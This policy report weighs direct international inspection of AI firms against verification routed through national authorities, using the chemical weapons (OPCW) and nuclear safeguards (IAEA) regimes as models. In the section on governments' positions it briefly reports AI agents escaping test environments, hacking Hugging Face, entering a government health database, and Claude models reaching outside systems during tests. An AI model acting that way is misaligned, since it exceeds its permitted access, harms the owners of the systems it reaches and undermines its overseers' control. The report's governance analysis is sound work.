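# Direct international access to AI firms versus verification routed through national governments

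## What it means to reach AI firms directly or through their governments

States that sign an agreement on advanced AI will want to know whether the other signatories keep to it. Checking this is usually called verification, which *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. For some dangerous technologies, states have set up a standing international body to do much of this work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to chemical plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons. No such body exists for AI. If states create one, they will have to decide whether its inspectors deal with the firms that build AI models or with the governments under whose laws those firms operate.

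In this report, an inspectorate is the international body that receives reports, carries out inspections and reports findings under an agreement. A national authority is the government office through which an inspectorate deals with firms on a state's territory. Under state-routed verification, firms report to their government, which passes information on and arranges access for the inspectorate. Under direct access, firms report to the inspectorate, which can question, test or enter them without a government decision each time. Direct access still rests on consent, but a state can give standing consent, which means agreeing once, in a treaty or a law, to later inspections that it will not approve one by one.

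Harack and colleagues similarly distinguish "direct" from "indirect" verification, and they expect states to disagree about which to use. The state doing the checking will tend to want direct verification because the information is more reliable. The state being checked will tend to prefer an intermediary because it can then shield its most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues don't favor either approach. Many agreements would require every member both to check others and to be checked, so the same government may well want direct access to its rival's firms while wanting verification of its own firms to go through the government.

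### One training run, two governments

Suppose a treaty requires firms to report large training runs. A training run is one continuous computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces or improves a model. A firm headquartered in state A starts a 60-day run in a data centre in state B. As the firm's home state, state A can summon the executives, demand documents and take the firm to court. The building, the chips and the power supply are in state B. Neither government can easily reach everything an inspector would want, so an inspector working through governments would have to go through both, and they may not be on good terms.

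Firms have reasons to split their work like this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to get round checks that depend on where the chips are. Harack and colleagues assume, as one of several deliberately pessimistic premises, that firms will be able to spread a large run over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, the 60-day run might also involve states C, D and E, and routing verification through governments would add another national authority for each.

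The board also describes a reporting scheme that computer scientists have been discussing. Developers would notify "their host government or a designated international body" before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would check for that notice before letting the run begin. The scheme is technically workable with either recipient, but the choice affects who learns of the run first. If the firm notifies state A, the inspectorate learns of the run when state A passes the notice on, and in the form state A gives it, whereas if the firm notifies the inspectorate, state A may have to ask the inspectorate about the run.

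### Six tasks, six choices

Verification consists of several jobs, and states can choose a route for each one separately. The table applies the two designs to the 60-day run. A declaration is a formal report of activities or facilities that the inspectorate then checks.

| Task | Through the state | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving declarations | The firm tells state A's national authority, which declares the run to the inspectorate | The firm files its declaration with the inspectorate |
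| Asking questions | The inspectorate writes to the authority, which questions the firm | The inspectorate writes to the firm |
| Entering premises | State B approves the visit, arranges it and sends an escort | Inspectors go to the data centre under the treaty's standing consent |
| Testing models | A government institute tests the model and forwards its results | Inspectors run their own tests |
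| Reaching findings | The authority judges whether the firm complied, and the inspectorate reviews that judgement | The inspectorate judges the firm's conduct itself |
| Imposing penalties | State A punishes the firm under its own law | The inspectorate fines the firm |

These tasks require different things from a government. An inspectorate can receive declarations with little more than a secure channel and a legal duty on the firm to use it. It may need the local police to enter a locked building. A fine is ineffective unless a court will enforce it, and courts belong to states. A treaty could therefore coherently have the firm report to the inspectorate, state B escort the inspectors round the data centre, and state A handle all punishment. It makes little sense to call such a regime "direct" or "state-routed" without specifying the task.

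### Four steps of directness

Even a single task can involve a government in more than one way. The four steps shown here illustrate this for access to the firm and its data centre.

1. Everything passes through the state. The inspectorate sees what governments send it and never meets the firm. International civil aviation works roughly like this, with an international organisation that audits how well states supervise their airlines. Harack and colleagues describe an AI version, "jurisdictional certification", in which the international body would judge how completely each state had written the agreed standards into its own law.

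2. The state arranges and accompanies. Inspectors see the site for themselves, but the national authority makes the arrangements and its officials come along, as they do on the OPCW's routine visits to chemical plants.

3. The state receives notice but cannot block. The inspectorate tells state B that it is coming. State B may send someone to watch, but it has no lawful way of refusing. The IAEA's short-notice visits come closest, in the states that have accepted them.

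4. The inspectorate acts alone. It writes to the firm, or turns up, and no government has a part in the matter. No worldwide body fits this step well. The nearest case is the European Commission, which can demand documents from an AI firm under the EU's AI Act without going through a national government, inside a union whose members have given it that power.

Some of these steps are larger concessions than others. At the second, inspectors can see the evidence for themselves. At the third, the government loses its veto, which is probably the largest concession on the list. The fourth mostly makes visits harder to anticipate, since a government that has notice of a visit can warn the firm.

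"Cannot block" means that the state has no legal right to block access. Harack and colleagues point out that a host state can always seize a site on its territory by force, and that any verification scheme has to allow for a state leaving the agreement in this way. At the second step, state B can postpone a visit and call it a scheduling problem, but at the third, turning inspectors away is an open breach of the treaty, and the other members can treat it as one.

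This report also draws the line between direct and state-routed access slightly differently from Harack and colleagues. Their test is whether the verifier has immediate access to the people, equipment and activities it needs to assess. An escorted visit to a data centre could pass that test, which would make the second step direct. Under the definitions above, access is state-routed if a government decides each time, so the second step is state-routed and direct access begins at the third.

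### What inspectors would check, and who has the evidence

An inspector at an AI firm would mainly want to examine computing use, training records and the behaviour of the finished model. The firm's control over the evidence increases roughly in that order.

Computing use is the most visible from outside. Large runs need many specialised chips, which take up space and draw a lot of electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders could verify, now or soon, how much computing power there is, where it is and how it is divided between training and everyday use. Satellite pictures and other intelligence can show roughly what data centres and power supply a country has, without anyone's cooperation. State B's regulators could also find out how much power the building in the example consumes. None of this reveals what the chips are computing. According to the board, even a tamper-detecting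 meter attached to the hardware, which is more intrusive, could record energy use and communication patterns over time but not the content of the computation.

For that, an inspector needs logs of the training run, records of where the training data came from, and evidence that the firm carried out the safety checks it promised. The firm keeps these on its own systems or on rented machines that it controls. The data centre's owner, a second private source in state B, can confirm when the run began and how many chips it used.

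Model tests are a third kind of evidence. Inspectors might give the model tasks in biology or hacking to see how much it could help an attacker. To do this, they need the model itself, or at least the ability to run it. The board judges that current techniques for inferring a model's capabilities from its internal workings cannot reliably prove anything to another party, so they are not yet an alternative to testing.

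Hardware might eventually do some of the inspector's work. Harack and colleagues propose equipping data centres with network devices that log all traffic between key machines and send the verifier cryptographic commitments, short digital fingerprints that fix what the data was without disclosing it. The firm could then prove later what it ran, and could not change its account. No existing system does all of this, but Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. Such a system would change what "entering premises" means, but states would still have to decide who receives the fingerprints. Inspectors would also still need to visit, because an operator who replaced a faulty chip inside a sealed unit would put the guarantee at risk unless an inspector watched.

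Governments hold less of this evidence than firms because firms build the models and run many of the tests. The board notes that only a small number of companies have the computing power, money and proprietary tools to build the most capable models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the UN in September 2026 that his company tests every model for dangerous capabilities and publishes the results, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. That summer, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

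Some governments have their own expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models and briefs ministers. But in November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to know how fast the technology was moving, he also spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

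A national authority would therefore often be passing on what a firm had told it. The authority can still compel answers, punish lies and compare the firm's account with intelligence that no international body would ever see. But routing verification through the state usually adds a step between the firm and the international body, and seldom replaces the firm as the source. The board is also clear that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks, so an inspectorate that merely collected firms' declarations would also have a weakness.

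### Where governments stand

On 23 September 2026 France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes part of the background, a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

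The heads of the firms asked for more international control. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure governmental and private channels for sharing safety incidents. That wording allows for either direct access to firms or verification through their governments. He also said that governments accountable to their people should shape the most important decisions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and asked states to work out how to verify what models can do. Such verification implies that someone would have access to the models, but his request leaves open whose officials would test them.

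Governments were much further apart. In ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the firms were right and that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), but its ambassador, Fu Cong, insisted that every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against exclusive technology blocs. China's support for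 shared governance does not amount to consent to foreign inspectors in its data centres.

The United States and China have together pursued narrower arrangements between their governments. Two days before the Council met, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that there had been tentative American outreach to China, including a possible hotline. The Center on International Cooperation lists a limited US–China deal on AI incidents among that week's developments. Such a hotline would be routed through governments almost by definition, since each side would hear about the other's firms from the other's officials.

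The British plan has a name, the "Manchester Compact", and so far a short text. When Burnham announced it on 30 November 2026 he listed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public hear about the risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
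- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third are relevant to the choice between the two designs, but neither settles it. "Independent experts" could mean an international inspectorate, a national institute or a private auditor paid by the developer. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which may narrow the possibilities.

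Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order matters for verification routed through governments, because a national authority needs domestic legal powers before it can make a firm declare a training run or let anyone into a data centre. Direct access would also need a legal basis, which would be harder to get from the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the British effort needs both on board.

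## How chemical weapons inspectors reach firms through national authorities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 member states, is the fullest working example of state-routed verification. OPCW inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants several times in an average week, but their owners owe the inspectors no legal duties. Still, Thakur and Haru (2006), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe its monitoring as reaching further into private business than anyone had contemplated before or had copied since.

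### What the convention requires of states

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers industry, lets states make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. In return, each state must open the relevant plants on its territory to verification. The article places no duties on companies. In the text published by the OPCW, almost every obligation falls on "each State Party", which must
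declare its chemicals and plants annually and give inspectors access.

Article VII requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do, and to back the ban with penalties. The state must also tell the OPCW what laws it has passed, and name or create a national authority as the "focal point" for dealings with the OPCW and other members.

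The Verification Annex contains the practical detail and binds states as firmly as the articles do. It uses three lists, or schedules, of chemicals, which the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and close relatives with almost no commercial use, Schedule 2 riskier ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The annex also covers plants that make none of these chemicals but could switch to them. States must declare such a plant if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and inspections begin at 200 tonnes.

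### One plant, from its figures to the inspectors' report

Suppose a British plant makes 300 tonnes a year of a dye ingredient that is on none of the schedules. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires the plant's owner to give the government the information it requests and to let OPCW inspectors in to check that information. Each year the owner enters its figures in a secure database run by the national authority, a unit of the energy ministry. The authority collects information from about 350 organisations, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, 66 of them reported in the same category as the dye plant.

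The authority has to check the figures before it sends them on. According to the statement of purpose of India's implementing law, available on Indian Kanoon, the authority must examine declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness. It also negotiates agreements on how inspections will run at particular facilities, coordinates the visits and protects confidential information.

Britain then declares the plant to the OPCW. If the 300-tonne figure is wrong, Britain has made an incorrect declaration. In 2025, 253 British organisations reported handling Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals in quantities below the thresholds. The authority includes these smaller users in national totals sent to the OPCW rather than declaring them individually.

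The OPCW chooses which plants to visit, and for the dye plant's category it chooses partly at random. It then sends the state a notice, which, according to a guide from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, includes the site, the type and purpose of the inspection, the inspectors' names and equipment, and when and where they will enter the country. The authority alerts the owner and arranges the visit, and its officials accompany the team.

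At the plant, the inspectors compare what they find with what Britain declared. The American Chemical Society calls routine inspections "cooperative events", which seems fair because they don't depend on an accusation against the plant. Inspectors occasionally take samples, as they did at one British plant in 2025. Before leaving, they go over their preliminary findings with the officials and the site's staff. The British government receives the final report and can add comments before the report goes to the OPCW's Director-General. If the declaration needs correcting, the OPCW asks Britain to correct it, and Britain raises it with the plant's owner.

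| Duty | Who owes it | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Report production figures | The firm | Its government, under national law |
| Declare the plant every year | The state | The OPCW and its members |
| Open the plant to inspectors | The state, under the convention | The OPCW and its members |
| Open the plant to inspectors | The firm, under national law | Its government |
| Avoid undue intrusion and protect secrets | The OPCW | The state |
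| Put a breach right | The state | The OPCW's members |
| Pay a fine or serve a sentence | The firm or its staff | The state that convicted them |

Inspectors' access to a British site rests on two separate duties. If the owner refuses to let them in, the owner breaks British law and Britain breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW can complain to Britain, but it has no claim against the owner.

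These duties depend mainly on where a plant is. According to the U.S. government, states could not agree during the negotiations whether a government "controls" a chemical agent developed abroad by a company it partly owns. The drafters therefore tied responsibility to places under a state's jurisdiction or control. States must also extend their criminal law to citizens who break the ban abroad, but they need not extend it to corporations. This was a compromise between supporters and opponents of wider reach.

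That compromise could leave a gap in the case of the 60-day training run described earlier, in which a firm from state A uses a data centre in state B. Under the chemical model, state B would have to declare the run, but state A, where the executives and most of the documents are, might not have to declare anything. An AI agreement modelled on the convention would have to add a duty for the firm's home state.

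### Why the drafters put governments in the middle

Inspectors go through national authorities partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention binds the states that join it, not companies. To reach companies, the drafters required each state to pass laws. The U.S. government reads the duty to "prohibit" private activity as a duty to legislate, and reports that the negotiators took "penal" legislation to include civil and administrative penalties as well as criminal ones.

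States also have enforcement powers that the OPCW lacks. A British official can demand documents under the 1996 Act, and a court can punish an owner who refuses. The OPCW's own measures are directed at governments, so they would put little pressure on a plant manager. When the OPCW has doubts about compliance, its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, consults the government concerned and can ask it to fix the problem by a deadline. After that, the Council can inform the other members, recommend measures, or take a grave case to the United Nations.

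Industry had its own reasons to prefer dealing with a national authority, which speaks the firm's language, works under familiar law, and can answer a question about a form without causing an international dispute. It is hard to tell from the treaty how much this preference influenced the negotiations. The American analysis does show that negotiators considered the possible harm to industry when they assigned chemicals to schedules. It also describes the national authority as a way to give each state a single point of contact.

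The arrangement also gives firms some protection. The OPCW must request only the information it needs and inspect as unobtrusively as the job allows, and a separate annex governs confidential information. A firm that thinks an inspector has overstepped can complain to the national official present, who represents an OPCW member state. Under direct access, the firm would need another way to complain.

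### How much the inspectors see

At the end of 2024, governments had declared 5,502 industrial facilities, of which 5,072 were open to inspection, in 80 states. The OPCW inspected 200 of them that year (OPCW, 2025). Before the pandemic it inspected 241 a year.

The inspectors concentrate on the most dangerous chemicals. In 2024 they visited 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 facilities, but only 137 of the 4,441 inspectable plants in the dye plant's category. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average plant in this category about once every 32 years. The OPCW therefore relies on information from governments for almost all of the industry in almost every year.

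The inspections suggest that governments' declarations are imperfect but that most of the errors are innocent. In 108 of the 200 inspections, the team recommended adding information to the declaration. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and wrong declarations sent three teams to plants that did not qualify for inspection. No inspection ended with an uncertainty about compliance on record.

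Trade figures allow a partial check without travel, since the exporting and importing states both declare a shipment. For 2023, states declared 807 shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and the figures for 567 of them did not match. A mismatch doesn't prove diversion, since two officials may have counted differently, but a real diversion could be hidden among the many clerical errors.

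National authorities vary widely. According to the OPCW, some consist of one or two people inside a ministry, while states with a large chemical industry may have a separate agency. National laws vary too. In September 2024, more than 27 years after the convention took effect, the OPCW was still helping São Tomé and Príncipe to draft and adopt implementing legislation (OPCW, 2025). Of the 90 states that had activities to declare for 2024, 21 missed the deadline, and Kuwait was almost a year late, judging by the dates in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

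A state without the necessary law must still submit a declaration to the OPCW, but it may be unable to make a company supply the figures. This matters little in a country with hardly any chemical industry, because there is not much to declare. It is more serious if a firm can choose where to operate.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections check what a state has declared, so they do not cover a plant that a government hides. The drafters therefore added challenge inspections, in which a member that suspects a violation can ask the OPCW to inspect a place in another member's territory at short notice, declared or not.

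*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five security agreements and their lessons for AI, notes that the accused state cannot refuse the inspection. The Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The state may still negotiate managed access, such as covering equipment unrelated to the accusation. On paper this is direct access as defined earlier, because the state has consented in advance and cannot veto the particular visit.

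No member state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW reported no requests in 2024 but still trained staff for the procedure that year.

Governments rarely explain why they have not requested a challenge inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. A request is a public accusation, and it may expose the intelligence behind it. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because someone moved the material beforehand, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. It can also respond by requesting an inspection of a site that the accuser wants to keep closed. A member can press the matter with less risk by asking for an explanation privately or through the Executive Council.

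Recent disputes fit this account. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes serious allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, about which the states involved had exchanged views through the Council. In February 2026, five European governments told the OPCW that, according to their own investigations, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with the toxin epibatidine. Russia replied with diplomatic notes, and the OPCW circulated the correspondence to all members. The Navalny case is weaker evidence than the Sudan case because a poisoning may offer no obvious site to inspect.

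The procedure may deter cheating even if no one uses it, but this is very hard to test. Its deterrent effect must weaken somewhat each time a grave accusation leads only to an exchange of letters.

The OPCW's staff cannot act when member states are reluctant to. On Sudan, the Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative" and that the matter was in the hands of member states. This limit is separate from the use of national authorities, since an AI inspectorate could route every visit through governments and still have the power to decide for itself when to start one.

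### Would the same model work for AI firms?

The best argument for applying this system to AI is that governments have already accepted it for chemicals. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and submit declarations under it. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the OPCW marked its 500th industry inspection in China in 2024. A government that would reject a foreign regulator for its AI firms might tolerate visits that its own officials arrange, and it could cite the convention to its parliament as a precedent.

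Wasil and colleagues also compare the chemical weapons system with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite that treaty until defectors exposed it. From this comparison, Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification. Their argument supports having inspections but doesn't show that they should go through the state. The chemical model might be much better than having no inspections and still be a poor fit for AI, which differs from chemicals in at least two relevant ways.

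The first is the number of firms. National authorities save the OPCW a great deal of clerical work. Britain's alone deals with about 350 organisations, most of them too small for the OPCW to hear of individually. So few companies can build the most capable AI models that an inspectorate could collect reports directly from all of them and visit each one every year, which leaves a much weaker administrative case for working through national authorities.

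Governments also have different incentives when the firm is an AI company. Britain has little reason to protect one dye plant among 66, but a leading AI company may be central to its home state's economy and military plans, and the official who forwards its declaration will know that. The government therefore has a stronger motive to interfere, although it is less necessary as an intermediary.

Verification through national governments would also be easier if nearly all the important AI firms and data centres were in a few countries, because only those countries would need competent authorities. It would matter less if a small state had no relevant law. This advantage would shrink if developers rented computing power wherever the authority was weakest, which is much quicker than building a chemical plant there.

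The other difference is what the inspectors verify. The dye plant's owner can weigh its product, and a junior official can compare 300 tonnes with a threshold of 200. Measuring a model's capabilities requires tests, and the results depend on who tests the model and how hard they try. A national authority that reported a finding about capabilities would therefore be passing on a judgement, and another government would be less likely to spot an error in it than in a shipping record.

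States could reduce this problem by declaring something countable, such as the computing power used in a training run. The inspectorate could then use a computing power threshold, much like the 200-tonne threshold, to identify which runs to look at. Someone would still have to test the models.

The convention already faces a version of this difficulty. It deliberately defines chemical weapons more broadly than its lists, covering any toxic chemical, even one not yet invented, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in a quantity that fits that purpose. Routine industrial verification, however, follows the schedules and production thresholds. For chemicals outside both, the U.S. government points to challenge inspections, which no state has ever used. These inspections are the part of the regime most like a search for dangerous AI capabilities, and they have no record of working.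 An AI treaty could copy the convention's tested system of declarations and routine visits, but it would need something better than challenge inspections.

### The OPCW and AI companies

The OPCW's Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI in December 2024 because AI is changing chemistry. The group's findings appear in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that AI tools already speed up the search for ways to make a chemical and help predict its toxicity. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a poison. The group was also concerned that automated laboratories that people can operate remotely could change the signs of weapons work that inspectors look for.

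The group mostly recommends study and dialogue. It wants the OPCW to keep monitoring the technology, engage systematically with leading academic and industrial developers, and run exercises based on realistic uses. It also sees value in developing indicators of misuse and sharing them with member states. Some of its proposals concern the OPCW's own work, such as using AI to process declarations. When the Director-General addressed the Council on 10 March 2026, the Scientific Advisory Board had not yet formally adopted the findings, and he had not yet endorsed them.

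None of this gives the OPCW power over an AI company. In the opinion article *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, Sofi (2026) points out that the OPCW cannot make a firm in San Francisco submit its model evaluations for review or disclose what its internal testers found. Nor must a firm consult the OPCW before releasing a model. This is because a company that trains models and makes no chemicals has no plant for a government to declare under the convention. A company that knowingly helped someone make a nerve agent could face prosecution under the national laws that Article VII requires, but inspectors have nothing to inspect if its model merely could help.

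For now, AI firms test their own models for weapons risks. Sofi describes an Anthropic job advertisement for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives, who would design tests of what the company's Claude models can do in those fields. He compares such staff to treaty verification officers, except that they answer to a company's board. He wants the law to require firms to submit their weapons-related evaluations to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. He also wants formal channels between AI developers and institutions such as the OPCW.

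A single government could take a first step without amending the treaty by requiring AI firms on its territory to report their tests of AI models for chemical weapons risks to its existing national authority, and then sharing the results with the OPCW. The firms would still answer to their own state, and the OPCW would learn only what that state chose to share.

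## How nuclear inspectors check a state's reports independently

The IAEA, like the OPCW, gets its reports on plants from governments, which are responsible for any errors in them. But IAEA inspectors can find out much more for themselves. They measure the uranium, leave cameras at the plants, and compare the state's account with satellite images and published sources. Verification is independent because the inspectorate draws its own conclusions from its own evidence, although the state remains its legal counterpart.

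Two model documents set the terms of nuclear inspections. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for the comprehensive safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, or INFCIRC/540, gives inspectors further powers in states that accept it.

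### From a plant's books to the state's report

A state that signs a comprehensive agreement accepts checks on all its nuclear material in peaceful use, and must set up a national system to account for it. The system divides plants into "material balance areas", where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator records every batch, and the state compiles its reports from those records. The state must send the IAEA an update within 30 days of the end of any month in which the stock changed, and a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. If officials think more than a set amount may be missing, they must report it without delay. In the EU, Euratom, a regional inspectorate, does much of this work.

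Nuclear material is accounted for like stock in a warehouse. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. Its books should then show 520 kg. If the stocktaking finds 517 kg, the missing 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". Measurement error could explain that gap if the measurements are accurate to within 4 kg, but if they are accurate to within 1 kg, the state has to explain it. The IAEA's technical conclusion for each zone is a statement of the amount unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy.

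### Checking the books against the uranium

Inspectors first compare the state's reports with the plant's own records, which the operator must keep for at least five years. If an official has altered a figure on its way to the IAEA, the two will not match. The inspectors then compare the records with the material itself. They can make their own measurements, check the calibration of the operator's instruments, watch staff take samples, and obtain duplicates of those samples. This second comparison should expose any records the operator has falsified, at least when the false amount is larger than the measurement error.

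Nuclear inspectors also visit far more often than chemical inspectors do. INFCIRC/153 allows up to 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor and sets a ceiling of at least 450 for larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. Within these limits, the IAEA has to keep its visits to the minimum that will do the job. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat note that routine inspection brings the IAEA into close contact with plant operators, so the two work together fairly directly even though the IAEA's legal relationship is with the state.

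The state still has some control over how inspections happen. It can reject a particular inspector, although repeated refusals go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. Its officials can accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay them. On routine visits, the inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" both sides have agreed in advance, and they can't operate equipment or give orders to staff. But the state doesn't get to approve each routine visit, because it gave standing consent when it signed, and the IAEA may carry out some visits unannounced.

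If the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material, it can report the state to the UN Security Council without showing that a diversion took place. This rule may be the most useful part of the agreement for AI. An AI inspectorate with a similar rule could treat missing training logs as a serious matter without having to prove what the firm had used the chips for.

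The IAEA also adjusts its effort to the quality of the state's accounting. One criterion is how independent the plant operators are of the national system that checks them. A government that depended heavily on its leading AI firm might do badly on that criterion.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Both comparisons start from recorded material. Uranium that was never entered in a plant's books produces no discrepancy, and if it is in a building the state has not declared, no inspector goes there to measure it.

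Iraq exploited this gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a UN commission uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme. According to Kerr and Nikitin (2017), of the US Congressional Research Service, annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities had left it "virtually undetected". The inspectors had been doing roughly what member states had asked of them. An IAEA paper from before the discovery describes inspections as mainly intended to confirm, on time, that a facility's records were correct.

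If the state's information was inadequate, INFCIRC/153 let the IAEA seek a "special inspection" with access to further places. But the IAEA had to consult the state first and get its agreement on access, with the Board stepping in if they disagreed. It also needed some reason to suspect a particular place. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection in North Korea, which refused. Special inspections have much the same weakness as the OPCW's challenge inspections, because both start with an open accusation.

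For AI, the equivalent of Iraq's secret programme would be a training run in an undeclared data centre, which inspectors could miss even if they verified every declared run.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA concluded from its experience in the early 1990s that verification also had to cover possible undeclared material and activities. It could take some of the new measures under existing agreements, but others required further legal authority, which its Board provided in May 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol.

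The protocol first widens what a state must declare to include activities that involve no nuclear material, such as research on the fuel cycle, the manufacture of certain sensitive equipment and the use of each building on a nuclear site. These details give analysts more to cross-check. For example, a country that makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but declares no enrichment will have to answer questions about those parts.

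It also lets IAEA inspectors visit locations well beyond the agreed strategic points and choose any location in the country for environmental sampling, normally at 24 hours' notice. If the state cannot provide access to a place outside its declared sites, it must try to meet the IAEA's needs at a nearby location or by other means. This is weaker than a guarantee of unconditional entry, but it makes the government responsible for finding an alternative.

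Inspectors usually take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth and sending it to a laboratory. Processing uranium scatters microscopic particles that are hard to clean away completely, and their composition can show how highly enriched the uranium is. Before the protocol existed, the IAEA had begun sampling at places it could already enter. The protocol let inspectors take samples in more places. A statement from shortly before the Board's vote, published by the Acronym Institute, describes the samples as a way to detect undeclared activities at specific locations.

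Finally, the IAEA now compares all of this with information that the state did not supply, including commercial satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and news reports. An inconsistency among these sources can show inspectors where to go, which they did not know in Iraq.

States join the protocol voluntarily, but under the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*, a state with a comprehensive agreement that joins must accept all of the measures. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in one year, 181 states had comprehensive agreements in force and 136 of those also had additional protocols. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in only 74 of the 136. For the other 62, it had not finished evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed. The unfinished evaluations suggest how much work it takes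 to show that something is absent, and they don't mean that the IAEA suspected those states of cheating.

### Cameras, seals and mailboxes

Inspectors are away from a plant for most of the year, so the IAEA uses equipment to monitor it between visits. A camera can record anyone who approaches a store of spent fuel. A seal on a container shows inspectors at their next visit whether anyone has opened it. Some newer devices send images, seal readings or measurements to the IAEA's offices, with encryption and authentication to show that nobody changed the data on the way. This evidence goes from the plant to the IAEA without the national authority compiling it first.

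The "mailbox" is a similar channel for declarations. It suits a plant that makes reactor fuel, where a lot of material can arrive and leave between two inspections. The operator records each receipt and each finished item in a secure record soon after the event, can't alter an entry later without leaving a trace, and keeps the items on site for an agreed period. Because inspectors arrive on a random date at short notice, the operator has to commit to its figures before knowing whether anyone will check them. The inspectors open the record and measure some of the listed items.

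A rough calculation shows why this works with few visits. Suppose the plant holds every item for ten working days, and inspectors make five random visits in a year of 250 working days. If the visits don't overlap, they cover 50 days' production, or a fifth of the total. If the operator falsifies one item, there is an 80% chance that no visit covers it. With ten well-separated falsifications, the chance that the visits miss them all falls to about 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The operator's real chance of escaping detection would be somewhat higher, because inspectors measure only a sample of the items.

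All of these channels depend on a government's consent. INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA install surveillance equipment and apply seals if the state has agreed to this in the detailed arrangements for its plants. The Additional Protocol also requires the state to permit unattended transmission of the data. A mailbox needs an inspection scheme that the state has accepted and an operator who will make the entries.

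| Evidence | Consent it rests on | If the state withdraws cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements at declared plants | The safeguards agreement, and acceptance of the inspectors | The IAEA has only its past results |
| Cameras and seals | Detailed arrangements with the state | Inspectors can't service or read them |
| Data sent from the plant | Permission to install and transmit | The data stop if someone cuts the link |
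| Mailbox declarations | An agreed inspection scheme | Entries stop, or nobody can check them |
| Samples from other locations | The Additional Protocol | No new samples |
| Satellite images and published sources | None | They remain available |

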